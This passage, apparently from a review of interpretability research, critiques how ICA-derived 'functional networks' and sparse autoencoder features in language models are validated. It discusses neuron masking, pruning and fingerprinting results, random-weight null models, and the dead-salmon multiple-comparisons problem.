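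Removing PC1 did not make the dictionary as a whole more stable. Between 44% and 68% of features recurred, about as many as before. Delisle and Tan also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that separate runs often produce different individual features, but that these features span largely the same spaces. Smith and colleagues had a similar problem with the fMRI networks they could not match between rest and tasks.

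Dictionary size is another choice that the data don't determine. In GPT-2, halving the standard dictionary of 3,072 directions increased the unexplained variance outside PC1 from 14.9% to 17.6%, and doubling it reduced the figure to 13.1%. A larger dictionary keeps improving the fit, as a higher model order does in fMRI, and it can split one feature into several narrower ones. For example, an SAE for satellite data may have one feature for forest or several for different kinds of forest, and we can't determine from reconstruction alone which version the network uses.

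Finally, the results have to beat those of a null model. Benson and colleagues fixed the directions of one SAE at random values and trained only the part that selects among them. Like the features of the fully trained SAEs, its features matched few land-cover groups and varied over short distances. Both properties therefore came from the sparsity limit, and neither is evidence that training found meaningful directions. The fully trained SAEs did reconstruct the data better, leaving only an eighth as much variance unexplained on AlphaEarth. Korznikov and colleagues had found a similar problem when they tested partly random SAEs on language models.

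A stronger null model randomises the network's weights. Benson and colleagues cite research in which SAEs for language models with random weights got about the same interpretability scores as SAEs for trained models. A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on the words that go in. It can therefore have a direction that responds to the word "after", and an annotator could label that direction correctly. A good score may therefore reflect the structure of the text, just as smoothing alone produced convincing gradients from noise in fMRI.

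This matters for the ICA audit too, because 65 of its 150 components responded mainly to words or surface form. Comparing them with random directions in the same trained network doesn't show whether they depend on training, since ICA might also find non-Gaussian directions in an untrained network. Liu and Han could test this by fitting ICA to the same models with random weights, mixing the two sets of components, and asking annotators to label them without knowing which set each came from. The word detectors might well appear in both sets. A component that responds when the text refers back to one of two alternatives would be much harder to explain without training.

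## Do fMRI-style networks in language models do any work?

Labelling a component shows what it responds to, but not whether the model uses it. To find out whether it does, a group at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an analysed language models much as researchers analyse fMRI scans. They ran ICA on the models' neurons, called the resulting components functional networks, and tested what happened when they switched off the neurons in these networks.

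### Tokens as time points

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B. They recorded the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a language model that process each token separately. GPT-2 has 9,216 of these outputs and ChatGLM3-6B has 114,688. The analogy works as follows:

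| Brain scan | Language model |
|---|---|
| Voxel | One MLP output, which they call a neuron |
| Time point | One token |
| One person's scan | One text |
| Map of a network | The component's strength in each neuron |

Dropping the weak values in each map left a list of neurons for each network.

This first study looked for independent time courses over tokens, which makes it temporal ICA, like *ICA Lens*. fMRI studies usually use spatial ICA instead.

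To look for networks that recur, Liu and colleagues analysed 100 texts together and kept ten components as templates. They then analysed 100 new texts one at a time. They did this with news, encyclopedia articles, maths problems and code. Two networks counted as similar if the neurons they shared made up more than 20% of all the neurons in either network. For example, two networks of 30 neurons had to share at least 11.

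Across the four kinds of text, GPT-2's components matched a template 2,716 times, Qwen's 648 times and ChatGLM's 19 times. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components from a short text are too few to show the same networks. This is plausible, because the number of components extracted has this effect in fMRI. But they did not repeat the search with more components, so the networks may also just not recur in ChatGLM.

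### Which reasons for spatial ICA survive?

The group's two later studies switched to CanICA, a form of spatial ICA designed for fMRI scans of many people. Most of the reasons for using spatial ICA on scans don't apply to a language model. Temporal ICA works poorly on scans because time points are scarce and blurred, but a model's tokens are not scarce or blurred. Spatial ICA also suits scans because the maps of pulse and head movement are unrelated to the map of a task, but a model has no pulse or head movement.

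Of the reasons ICA might work on fMRI, sparsity is the most likely to apply to language models too. If each process in the model involves only a few neurons, its map has heavy tails, which ICA can use. But the outputs of an MLP are coordinates of a vector that the layers pass along. In many models, one could rotate the axes of that vector and undo the rotation in the neighbouring weights without changing the text the model produces. A map that is sparse on one set of axes would be dense on another. Superposition is also a problem, because features that share neurons may overlap more than ICA's assumption of independence allows.

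A voxel also has neighbours and a place in the anatomy, which researchers use to tell a network from an artery. The order of neurons within a model's layer is arbitrary, because swapping two neurons along with their weights doesn't change what the model computes. Researchers therefore can't check a component by its location within a layer. But they also have no reason to blur neighbouring neurons together, so they avoid the false gradients that blurring produced in brain scans.

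### Switching networks off

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on several tasks and set the outputs of selected neurons to zero. They compared ten functional networks, together less than 2% of the neurons, with a random 15%:

| Accuracy of GPT-2 | Nothing removed | Random 15% | Ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 91.6% | 90.8% | 54.4% |
| Topics of news articles | 86.1% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
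| Grammatical or not | 77.8% | 73.8% | 57.7% |
| Duplicate questions | 87.6% | 87.2% | 81.0% |

The random sets were more than seven times as large and did much less damage, so the networks contain neurons that matter. On the news task, the researchers also removed one network at a time. Accuracy fell by less than 2.5 percentage points for six of the ten networks and by 16 to 29 points for the other four. Network size doesn't explain the difference. Two of the networks had 15 neurons each, but accuracy fell to 84.8% without one and to 67.5% without the other.

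The damage was more severe in the larger models, which answered from prompts without fine-tuning. Qwen's accuracy on sentiment fell from 84.4% to zero. Guessing between positive and negative would give about 50%, so a score of zero suggests that the model stopped giving usable answers rather than that it lost its knowledge of sentiment. ChatGLM still wrote a readable summary of a news story after a network of 4,016 neurons was removed, but it produced a long string of repeated numbers after the removal of a smaller network of 2,925 neurons.

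The reverse experiment kept only the neurons in the networks and switched off the rest. Liu and colleagues conclude that about 10% of the neurons are enough for acceptable performance. This holds for some tasks. GPT-2 sorted news with 84.6% accuracy using 830 neurons (9%), but it needed 2,109 (23%) to match its full score on grammaticality. Keeping more neurons also didn't always improve performance. Qwen scored 12% on news with 1,876 neurons, 0.6% with 7,423 and 73% with 10,274. The study didn't try keeping a random set of neurons of the same size, so we can't tell how much of this performance depends on choosing neurons by ICA.

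### A network or a few crucial neurons?

If performance falls when a set of neurons is removed, something in the set matters, but the set may not work as one unit. Losing a single neuron could account for the whole drop, or each neuron could do a separate job.

The overlap between networks makes this harder to judge. On the news task, the ten lists of neurons have 366 entries. If they cover less than 2% of GPT-2's neurons, as reported, the average listed neuron is on about two lists. Removing one network with 36 neurons lowered accuracy to 57.5%, almost as far as removing all ten. A few neurons shared by the networks whose removal lowers accuracy could therefore account for most of the effect.

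Masking a neuron sets its whole output to zero, which removes the contributions of other components as well as the one under test. Suppose a neuron's output is 5, of which 3 comes from the component under test and 2 from another. Subtracting the component would leave 2, but masking leaves 0. The experiment therefore tests the effect of masking neurons that ICA helped to choose, rather than the effect of removing the component itself.

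There is good evidence that a whole language model can fail when a few neurons are switched off. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for such neurons without ICA. They added noise to a short text 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activity changed. They then switched neurons off, starting with those that changed most, until perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen at least tenfold. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, switching off five neurons raised perplexity from 11 to over a million.

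When a 70-billion-parameter model was asked about the capital of France, the probability of "Paris" was 74% with one critical neuron off, 46% with two off, and 0.0005% with all three off. The model lost its language ability as a whole, so these three neurons are not a unit for geography. Most of the critical neurons were in the last step of the MLPs, which produces the outputs that Liu and colleagues analysed. A functional network that included these neurons would seem essential whatever its other neurons did. One could test this by masking the network again but leaving those few neurons on.

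### Pruning by network

In the second study, *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) used functional networks to decide which neurons a model can do without. They analysed each layer separately, using the neurons inside the MLPs instead of the MLPs' outputs. They gave every neuron the same mean and variance so that neurons with large values could not dominate. They then ran CanICA on 80 groups of 40 texts, with 128 components each time, and kept every neuron that was strong in at least one map.

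The table shows average accuracy on six tests of reasoning and knowledge after removing 20% of each model, without retraining:

| Method | What it uses to choose | Vicuna-7B | LLaMA2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | | 59.2% | 58.7% |
| CanICA | Functional networks | 54.2% | 52.9% |
| FLAP | How much activity fluctuates | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| LLM-Pruner | Dependencies between neurons | 52.0% | 51.0% |
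| Shortened LLaMA | Importance of whole layers | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| SliceGPT | PCA | 44.5% | 44.4% |

FLAP is the most informative baseline because it uses fluctuations in activity without looking for networks. CanICA did slightly better than FLAP on Vicuna and about the same on LLaMA 2. When both methods removed 30% and then applied the correction that FLAP normally adds after pruning, FLAP had lower perplexity on Vicuna (21.5 against 24.1) and LLaMA 2 (23.9 against 25.5). Grouping neurons into networks therefore added little to using fluctuation alone.

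CanICA's large lead over SliceGPT is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two methods differ in what they remove as well as in how they choose it. SliceGPT removes rows and columns of the weight matrices after a PCA. The CanICA procedure also discards the grouping of neurons in its last step. Each layer had up to 10,240 maps, nearly as many as the 11,008 feed-forward neurons in a LLaMA 2 layer. Liu and colleagues merged these maps, which kept the information about which neurons were strong in at least one map but lost the information about which neurons belonged together.

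### Networks as fingerprints

In the third study, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, used functional networks to detect whether one model derives from another, for example when a company copies an open model and presents it as its own. They gave both models the same ten texts, found 64 networks in each, and averaged the activity of each network's neurons at every token. They then correlated the ranks of these time courses for all 4,096 pairs of networks and took the highest correlation as the score, treating anything above 0.5 as strong. The baseline, REEF, compares the models' whole activation patterns:

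| Models | Common origin? | Network score | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 and Llemma, trained further on 700 billion tokens | Yes | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Mistral-7B and Solar, which has 16 more layers | Yes | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same family | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B | No | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| ChatGLM2-6B and LLaMA3-8B | No | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| LLaMA 2 and Amber, which has the same design | No | 0.30 | 0.37 |

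Picking the best of 4,096 pairs inflates the score, but the unrelated models are a useful control because their scores give a rough estimate of the inflation. The network score separated these model pairs better than REEF did, although the gap between 0.46 and 0.38 is small. The network score also held up after 50% pruning by a method that lowered REEF's score for Vicuna to 0.001.

However, a network can serve as a fingerprint just by being inherited, even if it does nothing in the model. LLaMA 2 and Llemma still scored 0.74 on random tokens, so the matching activity doesn't depend on meaningful text. Related models also inherit individual neurons. Liu and colleagues applied LLaMA 2's networks to the same neurons in its descendants and found average correlations from 0.32 to 0.89, compared with almost zero in unrelated models. The study did not test random groups of the same neurons, which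 might have matched too.

### Stronger controls

A convincing masking experiment would compare each network with random sets of the same size and similar activity, and with sets chosen by PCA or by activity alone. It would also show damage to one task and not to others. The three studies ran few of these comparisons:

| Control | Masking | Pruning | Fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sets of equal size | No, only larger ones | No | No |
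| Random sets with similar activity | No | No | No |
| Sets chosen by PCA | No | Partly (SliceGPT) | No |
| Sets chosen by activity alone | No | Yes (FLAP) | No |
| Damage specific to one task | No | No | No masking |

A control matched for size does not by itself rule out general damage. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that switching off a few critical neurons ruined two models that process images and text, while switching off equally many random neurons had a negligible effect. The critical neurons passed the size-matched test even though the damage was general.

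Damage that impairs one ability and largely spares others would be better evidence of a function. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), removing neurons chosen for their link to verbs changed 46.3% of verb labels, compared with 4.5% for random neurons. The equivalent figures for nouns were 22.3% and 4.9%. To show that the verb neurons are specific to verbs, removing them would also have to leave nouns mostly intact. The kinds of mistakes that damage causes can also be evidence. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) gave damaged models and stroke patients the same clinical tests and compared their mistakes in meaning and in speech sounds. The mistakes were similar enough to relate the models' errors to places in the brain, but the paper leaves open whether models and brains share an internal organisation.

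### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found voxels that seemed to respond. They had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 1,000 voxels of noise gives about 50 false positives.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues warn that research on artificial networks has the same problem. They gave BERT, a language model, random weights and ran PCA on its activations. Several components correlated with whether a film review was positive, at the uncorrected 5% threshold. A standard correction would remove this result, but other cases are harder to resolve. Classifiers trained on the real BERT's activations predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but a test could not distinguish them in any layer from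 classifiers trained on the activations of 100 random versions of the model.

Their proposed test repeats the whole analysis on B null models and calculates

p = (1 + number of null results at least as good as the real one) / (B + 1).

With 20 null models, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048. Liu and colleagues could test their template search this way by counting the matches in 20 copies of GPT-2 with random weights. For the masking experiment, the null should be other sets of neurons in the trained model, matched for size and activity, because an untrained model has no performance to lose. If masking each of 20 such sets did less damage than masking the 15-neuron network, p would be 0.048.

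Even a network that passes this test may not be the only one that explains the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a model in which two neurons, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either is on. Keeping only A or only B preserves the model's behaviour, so a keep-only experiment can't distinguish between them. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so both would look useless. The six GPT-2 networks whose removal seemed harmless could be backups of this kind.

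Forcing a neuron on gives more information. Turning A on while the input is off switches on the output, which someone who thought only B mattered would not predict. The equivalent for a functional network would be to copy its activity on one text into the model's run on another and predict how the model's answer changes.
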